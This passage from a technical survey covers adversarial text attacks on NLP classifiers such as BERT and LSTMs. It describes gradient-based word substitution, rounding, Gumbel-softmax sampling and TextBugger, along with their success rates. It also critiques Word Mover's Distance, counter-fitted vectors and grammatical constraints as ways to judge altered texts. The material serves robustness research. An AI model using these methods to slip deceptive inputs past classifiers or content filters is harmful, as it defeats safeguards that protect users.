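The same thing happened to a news report about vermin eating China's grain stocks. "Grain stocks" became "carrying stocks" in the headline and "gas stocks" in the text, and the classifier moved the report to another category. Grain was one of the five categories, so the attack had removed the words that put the report in the grain category.

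The attack treats every position separately, so it can change the same name in different ways. In a report about the Philippine company San Miguel, it replaced the bank abbreviation UCPB with "UME" in one sentence, "Bolivariano" in another and "Hyvinkaa" in a third. It also changed the full name from "United Coconut Planters Bank" to "United Coconut Compost Bank". After these changes, a reader can no longer tell how many banks are involved.

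The sign version damaged grammar the most. In a review of a television film, it changed "still gives you an eerie feeling" to "not gives you considered unnerving feeling". "Unnerving" is a good substitute for "eerie", but replacing "still" with "not" and "an" with "considered" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and "not" also introduces a negation. The attack changed 9 percent of the words in this review and almost 20 percent of those in a report on a share purchase, where it also changed the closing date from July 31 to July 29.

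These errors occur because the attack lacks constraints on grammar, meaning and which words it may change. It does not require a replacement to be the same part of speech, so an adverb like "still" can become "not" and an article can become "considered". It also does not check that a replacement preserves meaning, and words with neighbouring vectors can differ in meaning. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TEXTBUGGER* that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in one popular set of word vectors. The attack can change any word, including dates, names and function words that an attacker has no reason to change. Gong and colleagues calculated the Word Mover's Distance of the finished texts but did not use it to reject any.

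The attack also makes all its changes at once. It doesn't stop when the label flips or undo unnecessary edits, so reviews whose labels would flip with a small ε get the same ε as those that need the largest.

### Criticism and the one-word-at-a-time repair

In *Elephant in the Room*, a study of how to evaluate adversarial texts, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) retested all three methods. The outputs were incoherent, and at the stronger settings they shared very little wording with the originals.

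In 2021, Xu and colleagues criticised the method for treating all words as equally vulnerable and replacing every one with its nearest neighbour. This overstates the changes, because a word whose vector has barely moved is still its own nearest neighbour. In the "TahitiNut" review, 199 of the 200 words stayed the same. But the description is fairly accurate when ε is large enough to fool the classifier reliably, especially with the sign version.

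The repair they describe is to replace words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, and to stop as soon as the label changes. This limits the number of edits but doesn't ensure that the new words fit the sentence. TYC, a 2019 attack that works this way, turned a complaint beginning "unresonable and hard to deal with" into "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with".

Xu and colleagues compared TYC with other attacks on short Yelp reviews. They adjusted each attack until an LSTM classifier's accuracy fell from 96.8 percent to about 75 percent. They then measured how close the altered texts were in meaning to the originals, using a network that turns whole sentences into vectors. On a scale where identical texts score 100, TextFooler scored 84.1, HotFlip 38.1 and TYC −7.6, so TYC's outputs kept almost none of the original reviews' meaning.

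### The comparison in TextBugger

Li and colleagues used the rounding attack as a baseline for their own attack, TextBugger, and Lei and colleagues also compared their attack with the rounding attack. In its white-box form, TextBugger ranks words by gradient and then tries five edits on each: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking one, and replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours. It keeps the edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The table gives success rates on IMDB, with the share of words changed in brackets.

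| Attack | Logistic regression | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 2.7% (10%) | 1.3% (10%) | 0.8% (10%) |
| Sign version + rounding | 41.1% (8.7%) | 36.2% (10.6%) | 31.5% (9.0%) |
| DeepFool + rounding | 30.0% (5.8%) | 23.9% (2.7%) | 26.3% (3.6%) |
| TextBugger | 95.2% (4.9%) | 90.5% (4.2%) | 86.7% (6.9%) |

The results on a set of short film reviews were similar, with success rates of 24 to 35 percent for the two rounding attacks and 80 to 93 percent for TextBugger.

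TextBugger's advantage is large, but the comparison favors it. Four of its five edits misspell a word in a way that a reader can still recognize, but a word-level classifier treats the misspelling much as if the word had been deleted. The rounding attack can only choose words in the vocabulary. A fairer test would have limited TextBugger to the one edit that doesn't misspell the word.

The rounding attack's success also depends heavily on ε. A success rate of 36.2 percent lowers the classifier's accuracy from 89.4 percent to about 57 percent. Gong and colleagues got comparable results with an ε between 0.25 and 0.30, and much stronger ones at 0.40. With a larger ε, Li and colleagues would presumably have raised the baseline's success rate but changed even more words.

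The table more clearly shows that some of the gradient's information survives the rounding. The sign version changed about as many words as the random edits but succeeded about 15 to 40 times as often.

### Moving only towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, changed the second step of the procedure instead of the third. Their attacker may move a vector only in directions that lead to other words. For a word with vector v and each permitted substitute w_k, they define a direction of length one,

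d_k = (w_k − v) / ‖w_k − v‖

and build the perturbation as a weighted sum of these directions:

r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights then determines how large each α should be. To save time, the method uses only the ten nearest neighbours of each word.

If the weights start at zero, the gradient for α_k is d_k · ∇J. This is HotFlip's estimate of the effect of a swap, divided by the distance to the new word. In the two-dimensional example, HotFlip's estimate is 0.28 for changing "good" to "fine" and 0.56 for changing it to "bad". Sato and colleagues' method gives both words the same score, 0.49, because they lie in the same direction from "good". "Great" would score −0.3, because moving towards it lowers the loss.

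The weighted sum combines up to ten directions, so it still doesn't usually equal any word's vector. But instead of rounding it, the attacker can choose the substitute with the largest weight, however small the perturbation is, so the midpoint rule no longer applies.

Sato and colleagues compared the words their restricted perturbations pointed to with the words closest in direction to unrestricted ones. For the misused word "practise" in a learner's sentence, the restricted perturbation pointed to "play", the right correction, while the unrestricted one was closest to "UNFORTUNETELY".

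To produce an adversarial text, Sato and colleagues found the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the substitute that its weights favoured. In one film review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped the label from negative to positive. This change works well as an attack because it preserves the grammar and meaning, and readers would not notice it. But moving towards a real word does not always preserve meaning. In another example, the method pointed from "better" to "worse", which would reverse what the sentence says.

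Sato and colleagues didn't report how often such replacements fool a classifier. They mainly wanted to make the perturbations interpretable, but their method also reduced errors when used in training on film reviews. On IMDB, the error rate was 7.05 percent with ordinary training, 6.12 percent with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08 percent with restricted ones. On a smaller set of film reviews, the restriction reduced the error rate from 15.84 to 14.24 percent, although they had expected it to do some harm.

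### Optimising a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, adjusts probabilities instead of moving word vectors. It gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Almost all the probability starts on the original token, and gradient steps shift some of it to others.

The classifier still needs a vector at each position, so the attack uses the average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If a position has a probability of 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "fine", its vector in the earlier example is 0.9 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0.6, 0.4) = (0.96, 0.04). Rounding would turn this back into "good" every time, so a small change in the probabilities would have no effect. Guo and colleagues instead draw a word at random according to the probabilities, so one draw in ten gives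 "fine", and a small change in the probabilities slightly changes how often each word is drawn.

An average of many words, like a perturbed vector, is not a real word, and a classifier might respond to it in ways that no text could reproduce. Guo and colleagues therefore use Gumbel-softmax during the optimisation, which adds random noise to the probabilities and sharpens them so that most of the weight at each position falls on a single token. This makes the inputs resemble the texts that the attacker will eventually sample from the probabilities.

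The attack minimises the sum of three terms:

adversarial loss + λ₁ · (lack of fluency) + λ₂ · (difference in meaning)

The adversarial loss is positive until another label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. A fluency penalty adds up the negative log probabilities that a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. A third term measures how well the meaning is preserved by comparing each original token with the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on the surrounding words. All three terms have gradients, so the attacker can reduce them together. The attacker then draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that fools the classifier.

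In tests on 1,000 texts per dataset, Guo and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on IMDB and from 97.3 to 4.7 percent on Yelp. They also reused the probabilities from an attack on GPT-2 to attack a BERT classifier that they could query only for labels. Texts drawn from those probabilities lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 8.5 percent with an average of 116 queries. TextFooler lowered it to 13.6 percent with 1,134 queries that returned confidences.

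Without the fluency penalty, the attack changed a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union to include "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Adding the penalty produced real words in plausible places, but the altered text described talks with Barcelona instead of the European Union.

The penalty for changes in meaning is evidently too weak to prevent them, because an attacker can always accept some change in meaning to get a larger adversarial effect. In one example, where the classifier has to compare two sentences, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the label changed from contradiction to entailment. But removing "no" removes the contradiction, so the label should have changed. Guo and colleagues cite the same substitution as evidence that their penalties preserve parts of speech without an explicit rule, although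 "no" is a determiner and "varying" is not.

The method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also has to optimise one number for every combination of position and vocabulary entry, which means three million numbers for a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. An attack takes about 20 seconds per text.

### Rounding in later work

In 2021, Berger and colleagues adapted the original idea for attackers without access to gradients. Their algorithm tries several neighbours of a word and records how much each one helps the attack. It then adds up the directions to those neighbours, giving more weight to those that help more over a shorter distance. Finally, it moves the word's original vector along this sum and picks the word nearest to the result.

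*Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023) avoids the midpoint rule by excluding the original word from the search. After a gradient step, it picks a different token whose vector is similar enough to the moved vector. With a suitable similarity threshold, this changed only one or two words per news article.

*TextGrad* (2022) is closer to Guo and colleagues' approach because it also samples words instead of rounding. However, it jointly optimises which positions to change and which substitutes to use, so not every word is open to change.

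Two papers from 2026 confirm that rounding still removes small perturbations on newer models. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* perturbed a model's token vectors during training and then looked up the nearest token for each. No token changed on any task, although the perturbations substantially altered the vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measured the gaps between all 30,522 token vectors in a small version of BERT, defining the gap between two vectors as their largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest gap was 0.030, and the median gap to the nearest neighbour was 0.106. The paper's guarantees cover perturbations of only 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, so they do not extend to swapping one token for another.

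*TROPT* (2026), a toolkit for optimising text against a model, includes Guo and colleagues' method and PEZ, a 2023 method that rounds at every step. PEZ keeps an unrounded copy of each vector. It computes the gradient at the rounded word but applies the step to the unrounded copy, so movements too small to change a word add up. In the two-dimensional example, if the gradient kept pointing the same way, four steps of 0.06 would take "good" past the midpoint at 0.2 and turn it into "fine". If each step started from the rounded word instead, the word would stay "good" however many steps were taken.

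## Word Mover's Distance as a measure and a limit

Changing "cliché" to "TahitiNut" and changing "4/10" to "7/10" each count as one edit. Gong and colleagues wanted a measure that also reflects how far the new word is from the old one, so they scored their altered texts with Word Mover's Distance (WMD). *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) had introduced WMD to compare whole documents, such as news reports and recipes.

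### How the distance works

WMD treats a text as a set of points, one for each distinct word, placed at the word's vector. Kusner and colleagues first remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "in". Each remaining word i then has the weight

d(i) = occurrences of word i / total number of words

so the weights in a text add up to 1. In a text of four different words, each weighs 0.25.

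To turn one text into another, all the weight has to move from the first text's points to the second's. Moving one unit of weight from word i to word j costs c(i, j), the straight-line distance between their vectors. If T(i, j) is the amount that travels from i to j, the WMD is the smallest possible value of

Σ T(i, j) · c(i, j)

where no T(i, j) is negative and two constraints hold:

- Σⱼ T(i, j) = d(i), so each word in the first text sends out exactly its own weight.
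- Σᵢ T(i, j) = d′(j), so each word in the second text receives exactly its own weight.

This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can solve it exactly.

Kusner and colleagues compare two sentences with "The President greets the press in Chicago". One is "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois", which means nearly the same, and the other is "The band gave a concert in Japan". Without stop words, neither shares a word with the original, so a method that only counts shared words gives both the same distance from it. Each sentence has four words left, so each word contributes a quarter of the distance it travels to the Word Mover's Distance.

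| Destination | From the Obama sentence | Contribution | From the band sentence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Obama | 0.45 | band | 0.49 |
| greets | speaks | 0.24 | gave | 0.42 |
| press | media | 0.20 | concert | 0.44 |
| Chicago | Illinois | 0.18 | Japan | 0.28 |
| Total (WMD) | | 1.07 | | 1.63 |

The distance from "Chicago" is 0.72 for "Illinois" (four times 0.18) and 1.12 for "Japan". The Obama sentence is closer on every word, though only slightly on the first.

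WMD can also split a word's weight between several words. "Obama speaks in Illinois" has three words left, each weighing a third, but each word in the President sentence can receive only a quarter. Each of the three words therefore has a twelfth left over, which goes to "press". The WMD is 1.30. If the other three words contribute the same as before, "press" accounts for 0.43 of this, compared with 0.20 when it was matched with "media".

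### Cheaper versions

The best general method for solving the linear programme takes time proportional to p³ log p, where p is the number of distinct words, so doubling p multiplies the time by a little more than eight. This seriously slows an attacker who wants to check thousands of candidate texts.

Kusner and colleagues give two faster approximations, neither of which can exceed the true WMD. The centroid distance is the distance between the average word vectors of the two texts. The relaxed WMD drops one of the two constraints. Without the limit on what a word may receive, each word simply sends all its weight to its nearest counterpart. Dropping the other constraint gives the same calculation in the opposite direction, and the relaxed WMD is the larger of the two results:

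max{ Σᵢ d(i) · minⱼ c(i, j), Σⱼ d′(j) · minᵢ c(i, j) }

The time now grows with p² instead of p³ log p. Because the approximations never overestimate the distance, a program can use them to rule out distant texts without solving the full problem. Kusner and colleagues ruled out up to 95 percent of documents this way on some datasets when searching for a text's nearest neighbours. An attacker with a fixed limit on WMD could reject candidates the same way.

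The relaxed version works less well on texts that share many words, as Werner and Laber (2019) note in *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants via properties of distances between embeddings*. This affects adversarial texts, which share nearly all their words with the originals. Suppose an attacker changes "good plot, good acting, bad music" to "good plot, bad acting, bad music". Every word in either text also occurs in the other, so each has a counterpart at distance zero and the relaxed WMD is zero. The true WMD is a sixth of the distance between "good" and "bad". Werner and Laber describe a fix that first cancels the weight the texts have in common and then moves only the excess.

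Johnson (2022) measured the trade-off in *Binary Encoded Word Mover's Distance* on 300 sets of three Wikipedia articles. The task was to find the two most closely related articles in each set, so random guessing would be wrong two thirds of the time.

| Measure | Error | Seconds per set |
|---|---|---|
| WMD | 38.9% | 23.18 |
| Relaxed WMD | 59.4% | 19.39 |
| Centroid distance | 43.6% | 0.006 |

The relaxed version of Word Mover's Distance did little better than guessing and saved little time. Johnson used plain Python code, and faster libraries exist, so the times reflect the code more than the method. The centroid distance did well, but this is less reassuring for judging adversarial texts because the measure is similar to the spaCy score that Samanta and Mehta used, which stays almost the same when a few words change.

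### What one substitution costs

For an attack that only replaces words, nobody needs to solve a linear programme. Suppose a text has L equally weighted words and the attacker replaces a with b. One permitted way to move the weight is to leave all the other words where they are and send a's weight, 1/L, straight to b. The WMD is therefore at most

‖a − b‖ / L

the gap between the two vectors divided by the length of the text. It is in fact exactly this, because a detour through other words is never shorter than the straight line. For n replacements, the same argument gives an upper limit of n/L times the average gap.

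In Miyato and colleagues' word vectors, scaled to length one, "good" and "bad" are about 0.85 apart. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" gives a WMD of 0.17 if all five words count, or 0.42 if only "good" and "movie" do. In a 215-word film review, the same swap gives 0.004. An attacker could reverse ten judgements in that review, probably enough to turn praise into criticism, and stay within 0.04 of the original. Replacing every word with an unrelated one would give a WMD of about 1.4, the distance between two vectors of length one at right angles.

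A single limit on the WMD of whole texts is therefore stricter for short texts than for long ones. A limit of 0.04 would permit those ten reversals but forbid even one change from "good" to "bad" in the five-word review. Multiplying the WMD by L would remove this effect, because one such swap would then count as 0.85 in a text of any length.

Deletions behave similarly. When a word is deleted, its weight spreads evenly over the remaining words, so the WMD is the average distance from the deleted word to the others, divided by L. Deleting a word that reverses the meaning adds about as much to the WMD as deleting any other. It may add nothing if the calculation ignores stop words, because stop-word lists usually include "not" and often "never". TextFool, for example, deleted "never" from the complaint that a film's stories are "never elevated into a meaningful whole". A WMD calculation that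 ignored "never" as a stop word would have found no change.

### Gong and colleagues' scores

*Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* gives the WMD of each printed example next to the share of words changed. Dividing the WMD by that share estimates the average distance between a changed word and its replacement.

| Method | Change | Share of words changed | WMD | Average jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
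| DeepFool | "cliché" to "TahitiNut" | 0.50% | 0.0317 | 6.3 |
| DeepFool | "SPECIAL DIVIDEND" to "OFFERS SHARES" | 1.25% | 0.0817 | 6.5 |
| DeepFool | "MLN" to "ARL" | 0.77% | 0.0556 | 7.2 |
| Sign | television film review | 9.30% | 0.3979 | 4.3 |
| Sign | report on a share purchase | 19.72% | 0.9414 | 4.8 |
| Sign | report on the Federal Reserve | 11.46% | 0.6628 | 5.8 |
| Gradient value | "4/10" to "7/10" | 0.27% | 0.0089 | 3.3 |
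| Gradient value | San Miguel report | 7.50% | 0.5851 | 7.8 |
| Gradient value | report on grain stocks | 1.53% | 0.1249 | 8.2 |

The last column assumes that the WMD calculation included the same words as the share of words changed. If it left out stop words, each remaining word carried more weight and the jumps were shorter than listed. For example, if half the words in the "TahitiNut" review were stop words, the jump would be 3.2 instead of 6.3. The sign method changed many function words, and its averages might be low because these counted towards the share but not the WMD. With several changes, the average may also understate the distance between old words and their replacements, because WMD uses the smallest total distance, which may come from pairing the words differently.

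The edit that reversed the reviewer's verdict has the smallest WMD in the table. The "TahitiNut" edit, which any reader would notice but which doesn't change the verdict, has a WMD 3.6 times as high. On a log scale, about half of this difference comes from the lengths of the texts (370 and 200 words), and the rest comes from the distance between the vectors of the original and replacement words. The original and replacement ratings have similar vectors because both appear at the end of reviews.

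WMD also adds little here to a count of edits. The nine examples fall in the same order whether ranked by WMD or by the share of words changed, except that the San Miguel report and the television film review trade places. Gong and colleagues acknowledged that the two measures were closely related, but preferred WMD because they planned to add insertions, deletions and paraphrases, which change a text's length. They also concluded that WMD was a valid measure of quality, but they did not ask readers to rate the texts, so they had no independent measure of quality to compare it with.

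The scores are not comparable with those from other papers. Changing a fifth of the words in the report on a share purchase gave a WMD of 0.94, while replacing every word in Kusner and colleagues' Obama sentence gave 1.07. The two papers used different word vectors, and longer vectors produce larger distances. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so Gong and colleagues' jumps of 6 or more must come from much longer vectors.

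### Scoring, filtering and minimising

Gong and colleagues used WMD only to score finished texts. Their attack chose substitute words by the distance between individual word vectors.

Lei and colleagues used WMD as a filter instead. Before the search begins, their attack discards any candidate sentence or word too far from the original. Comparing sentences requires the full WMD calculation because a paraphrase may have a different number of words. Changing one word also affects the distance more between sentences than between whole reviews, because sentences are much shorter.

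When the filter compares two single words, the WMD is the distance between their vectors, because the first word's whole weight of 1 moves to the second. Limiting the WMD of single words is therefore the same kind of rule as Ebrahimi and colleagues' requirement that the cosine similarity be above 0.8. For vectors of length one, that requirement corresponds to a WMD below 0.63. Their rule would exclude "bad" as a substitute for "good" in Miyato and colleagues' vectors, but a WMD limit of 0.9 would allow it.

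An attacker could also try to minimise WMD, searching for the text that changes the label at the smallest distance from the original. Gong and colleagues left this to future work. Researchers have also minimised WMD for other purposes. *Data Augmentation for Text Generation Without Any Augmented Data* (2021), for example, trains text generators with WMD as a loss function, using squared distances between the vectors.

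Minimising WMD would probably make an attack worse by favouring words with the opposite meaning. The attacker would be looking for words that are close to the original but strongly affect the classifier, and antonyms often meet both conditions. For example, "bad" is close to "good" in embedding space, and few other words would do as much to change the label of a positive review. WMD already fails to penalise such swaps when it is used only as a score, and using it as the objective would lead the search towards them.

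### Word order

WMD ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words with the same weights, so no weight has to move and the distance is zero. Scrambling a whole review into nonsense also gives a distance of zero. A classifier that only counts words will give the scrambled review the same label, but an LSTM or a convolutional network may not. An attacker could therefore change the label from one of these networks with unreadable text at a WMD of zero.

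WMD ignores word order, which is sometimes an advantage. In *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) compared WMD with several scores that count shared sequences of words. They scored four captions against a reference about a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake. WMD is converted to a similarity, so higher is better in every column and an identical caption gets a WMD score of 1. The basic caption describes a man wearing a life jacket "in a small boat on a lake", and the other three are variations on it.

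| Caption | BLEU | ROUGE | CIDEr | WMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic caption | 0.45 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 0.19 |
| Boat and lake moved to the front | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| "Guy" for "man" and "vest" for "jacket" | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| "At sunset" added to the end | 0.45 | 0.66 | 2.01 | 0.18 |

The second caption means the same as the first, and only WMD gives both the same score. But it would also give that score to "a lake wearing a man is in a small jacket on a life boat".

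The third caption shows a different weakness. WMD is meant to account for related words, but it penalises two near-synonym substitutions quite heavily. Changing "man" to "guy" and "jacket" to "vest" barely affects the meaning, yet it almost halves the WMD similarity. Adding "at sunset", which is new information, hardly changes the score.

### Close to a count of changed words

The explanation is that most unrelated words are about equally far apart. Werner and Laber measured the distance from "cat" to every other word in a collection of Amazon reviews. A few words were close, but the vast majority were between 1.2 and 1.4 away. This happens because most pairs of vectors in a 300-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

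Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021) found in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* that related words are often not much closer together than unrelated ones. (This is a different Sato from the one who restricted perturbations to the directions of real words.) "Obama" is 1.174 from "President" and 1.342 from "band", while "greets" is 0.978 from "speaks". As a result, one absurd substitution can give a smaller WMD than two sensible ones. Changing "Obama greets" to "band greets" gives 1.342/2, or 0.67, while changing it to "President speaks" gives (1.174 + 0.978)/2, or 1.08.

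If every pair of different words were the same distance m apart, the WMD after n substitutions in a text of L words would be at most m·n/L, and exactly that if the new words did not already occur in the text. WMD would then be the number of changed words multiplied by a constant. Sato and colleagues proved that, for any two texts, WMD equals the total difference between their word frequencies when every pair of different words is 2 apart. In their experiments, real WMD values followed this simple measure closely with 300-dimensional vectors, but much less closely with five-dimensional ones.

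Sato and colleagues also questioned the original evidence for WMD. Kusner and colleagues had tested it by giving each document the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and it beat word counts by a wide margin. But they had not divided the word counts by document length, so two documents on the same topic could seem far apart just because one was longer. WMD includes this division in its weights. The table shows average error rates on the same eight datasets, relative to word counts divided by document length.

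| Measure | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Word counts, as in the original study | 3.02 |
| Word counts divided by document length | 1.00 |
| WMD | 0.92 |
| Divided word counts, with less weight on words that many documents contain | 0.86 |
| WMD, with less weight on words that many documents contain | 0.80 |

Most of the apparent advantage came from the division. The datasets also contained duplicate documents, and removing them reduced WMD's advantage over corrected word counts from 8 to about 5 percent. Sato and colleagues think the remaining improvement is real. They also found that the official code scaled all word vectors to length one, which the original paper had not mentioned. The worked example above probably used unscaled vectors, since its contribution of 0.49 for "band" implies a distance of 1.96 from "President". Two vectors of length one would have to point in almost opposite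 directions to be that far apart.

Findings from document classification do not transfer completely to judging adversarial texts. Two news reports differ in most of their words, many of them unrelated, whereas an attack that picks substitutes from close neighbours works in the region where distances vary most. WMD can still distinguish "great" from "guitar" as a substitute for "good". Gong and colleagues' vocabulary and large steps led to substitutes far from the original words, which may be why their scores follow the edit counts so closely. *Moving Other Way* (2022), which reviews extensions of WMD, describes one that replaces straight-line distance with cosine similarity and weights each word by the length of its vector.

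### Opposites and counter-fitted vectors

Distance is a poor guide to meaning when a word's close neighbours include its opposites. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) listed the nearest neighbours of several words in GloVe, the same family of vectors that Gong and colleagues used. The five nearest to "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest to "east" was "west".

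Counter-fitting moves existing vectors to correct this, using lists of synonyms and antonyms. It measures distance as d = 1 − cosine similarity and minimises the sum of three terms, written here with v for the old vectors and v′ for the new ones:

- For each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d(v′₁, v′₂)). This pushes opposites apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, d(v′₁, v′₂), which pulls them together.
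- For each word and its original neighbours, max(0, d(v′₁, v′₂) − d(v₁, v₂)). This penalises neighbours for drifting apart, so that a word takes its neighbourhood with it when it moves.

In Miyato and colleagues' vectors, "good" and "bad" have a cosine distance of 0.361, so the pair would add 0.639 to the first term. This penalty would disappear only once the distance reached 1.

Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

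They tested the new vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. The correlation between the GloVe distances and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. A single person's ranking has an average correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ranking, so the Paragram vectors came fairly close to human performance. Antonyms helped more than synonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone raised the GloVe correlation to 0.52, while synonyms alone raised it to 0.46.

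These vectors became a common source of substitutes for attacks, including TextFooler. But Lei and colleagues used the original Paragram vectors. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) notes that Paragram's training doesn't take antonyms into account. Its similarity scores were far too high for pairs such as "sunset" and "sunrise", "north" and "south", and "go" and "come". A distance limit based on Paragram vectors could easily allow such swaps.

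Counter-fitting fixed those three pairs but not "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast", which differ in meaning but aren't listed as antonyms. It also can't help with ratings such as "4/10" and "7/10", which no thesaurus lists as antonyms, or with names and dates. Counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart without considering where either word stands in relation to the rest of the vocabulary. The 2017 paper introduced a successor, ATTRACT-REPEL, which compares each pair with other words before moving it.

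The correction helps far more with single words than with whole texts. Moving "good" and "bad" to right angles increases their straight-line distance from 0.85 to 1.41, so a filter that limits single-word distances to 0.9 now rejects the swap. In a 215-word review, the WMD of the same swap rises only from 0.004 to 0.007, so any limit that allows a few ordinary synonyms still allows it.

### Vectors that depend on context

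The versions of WMD described so far give a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "man" has different vectors in "the man bites the dog" and "the dog bites the man". In *MoverScore*, Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) combined such vectors with WMD, partly because fixed vectors can't capture word order or the way words combine. With their method, the distance between a sentence and a reordered copy is usually above zero. They designed it to compare machine-written text with human references, and found that it agreed well with human judgements of quality.

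BERTScore, from the same year, also uses context-dependent vectors but matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, without limiting how much weight any word can receive. *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance* (2020) points out that this matching is the solution of the relaxed WMD. The full calculation seems to add little once the vectors reflect context. *BERTScore* (2019) found that replacing its matching with WMD did not consistently improve results on machine translations.

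Both scores still average over all the words in a text, so one decisive word has little effect on the score of a long text. *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (2022) predicts that BERTScore will cope with sentences in which two people swap roles, but will have trouble when a small part of the text, such as a negation or an antonym, creates a strong contrast. Changing one word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, which might make the contrast more visible, but most words in a long review are too far from the edit for their vectors to change much.

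## Grammatical constraints and the errors each one misses

Limiting the distance between word vectors does little to keep a text grammatical. "Film" and "films" have neighbouring vectors, but only "film" can follow "an interesting". Most attacks therefore add grammatical constraints. Morris and colleagues treat each constraint as a true-or-false function of the original and altered texts. An altered text succeeds only if it fools the classifier and every function is true. A constraint can err by accepting a bad text or rejecting a good one.

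### Six tests on one sentence

Attackers can choose from six main kinds of test:

- A part-of-speech constraint requires the new word to be in the same class as the old one.
- A rule tied to an edit, such as Samanta and Mehta's, lets a program delete an adverb or insert one before an adjective.
- An agreement test requires the new word to have the same number or tense as the old one.
- A probability limit rejects a text that a language model finds much less likely than the original. (A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it.)
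- A rule-based grammar checker searches the text for patterns on a list of known errors.
- A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The attack accepts only its top predictions.

The table shows these tests applied to "it was an interesting film". A dash means the test doesn't apply. The results for the two language-model tests are what one would expect from a good model with a sensible threshold.

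| Edit | Result | Part of speech | Adverb rule | Agreement | Probability limit | Grammar checker | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "interesting" to "dull" | an dull film | pass | – | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| "interesting" to "art" | an art film | fail | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "interesting" to "edible" | an edible film | pass | – | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| "interesting" to "awful" | an awful film | pass | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
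| "film" to "films" | an interesting films | pass | – | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| insert "truly" | an truly interesting film | – | pass | – | fail | fail | fail |

Replacing "interesting" with "dull" in "an interesting film" passes the part-of-speech constraint because both words are adjectives, and it passes the agreement test because English adjectives have no number or tense. But the attack leaves the article unchanged, which produces the ungrammatical "an dull film". Inserting "truly" before "interesting" causes the same error, even though it follows the adverb rule exactly. The part-of-speech constraint also rejects "an art film", which is good English, because "art" is a noun.

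"Awful" passes every test that applies, although it turns praise into criticism. "Engaging", a fair synonym of "interesting", would have the same row. Synonyms and antonyms fit into the same places in a sentence, so no grammatical test can separate them. In one of TextFooler's outputs, a film that was "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "just memorable". The classifier's label switched from negative to positive with 99.8 percent confidence, and many readers would also call the new version positive.

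### Word classes, number and tense

Part-of-speech constraints differ in how finely they divide words. With only four broad classes, "compare" and "compares" are both verbs, so the constraint allows "I can't compares". Finer schemes distinguish singular from plural nouns and give each verb form its own tag, so requiring a replacement to have the same tag as the original word catches most of the errors that an agreement test would.

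Even the most detailed part-of-speech tags miss errors that depend on how a particular word combines with others. "Told" and "said" are both past-tense verbs, but "she told him the plot" can't become "she said him the plot". A 2020 attack by Zheng and colleagues also swapped one past-tense verb for another when it changed "those freed had spent at least 25 years in prison" to "those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison".

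### Probability limits and masked words

A language model can catch many of these errors because it assigns a probability to the whole combination of words. Attackers usually convert this probability to perplexity, P(x)^(−1/N), where P(x) is the probability of a text x of N words. A perplexity of 100 means that each word is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely words.

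*A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2021) rejects a substitute if it raises the sentence's perplexity by more than 20. The unaltered sentences had an average perplexity of about 128. At that level, the limit allows a swap to make a 20-word sentence about 18 times less likely, or (148/128)^20, and a 40-word sentence about 330 times less likely. A swap that makes the sentence 100 times less likely would therefore be rejected in the shorter sentence but accepted in the longer one.

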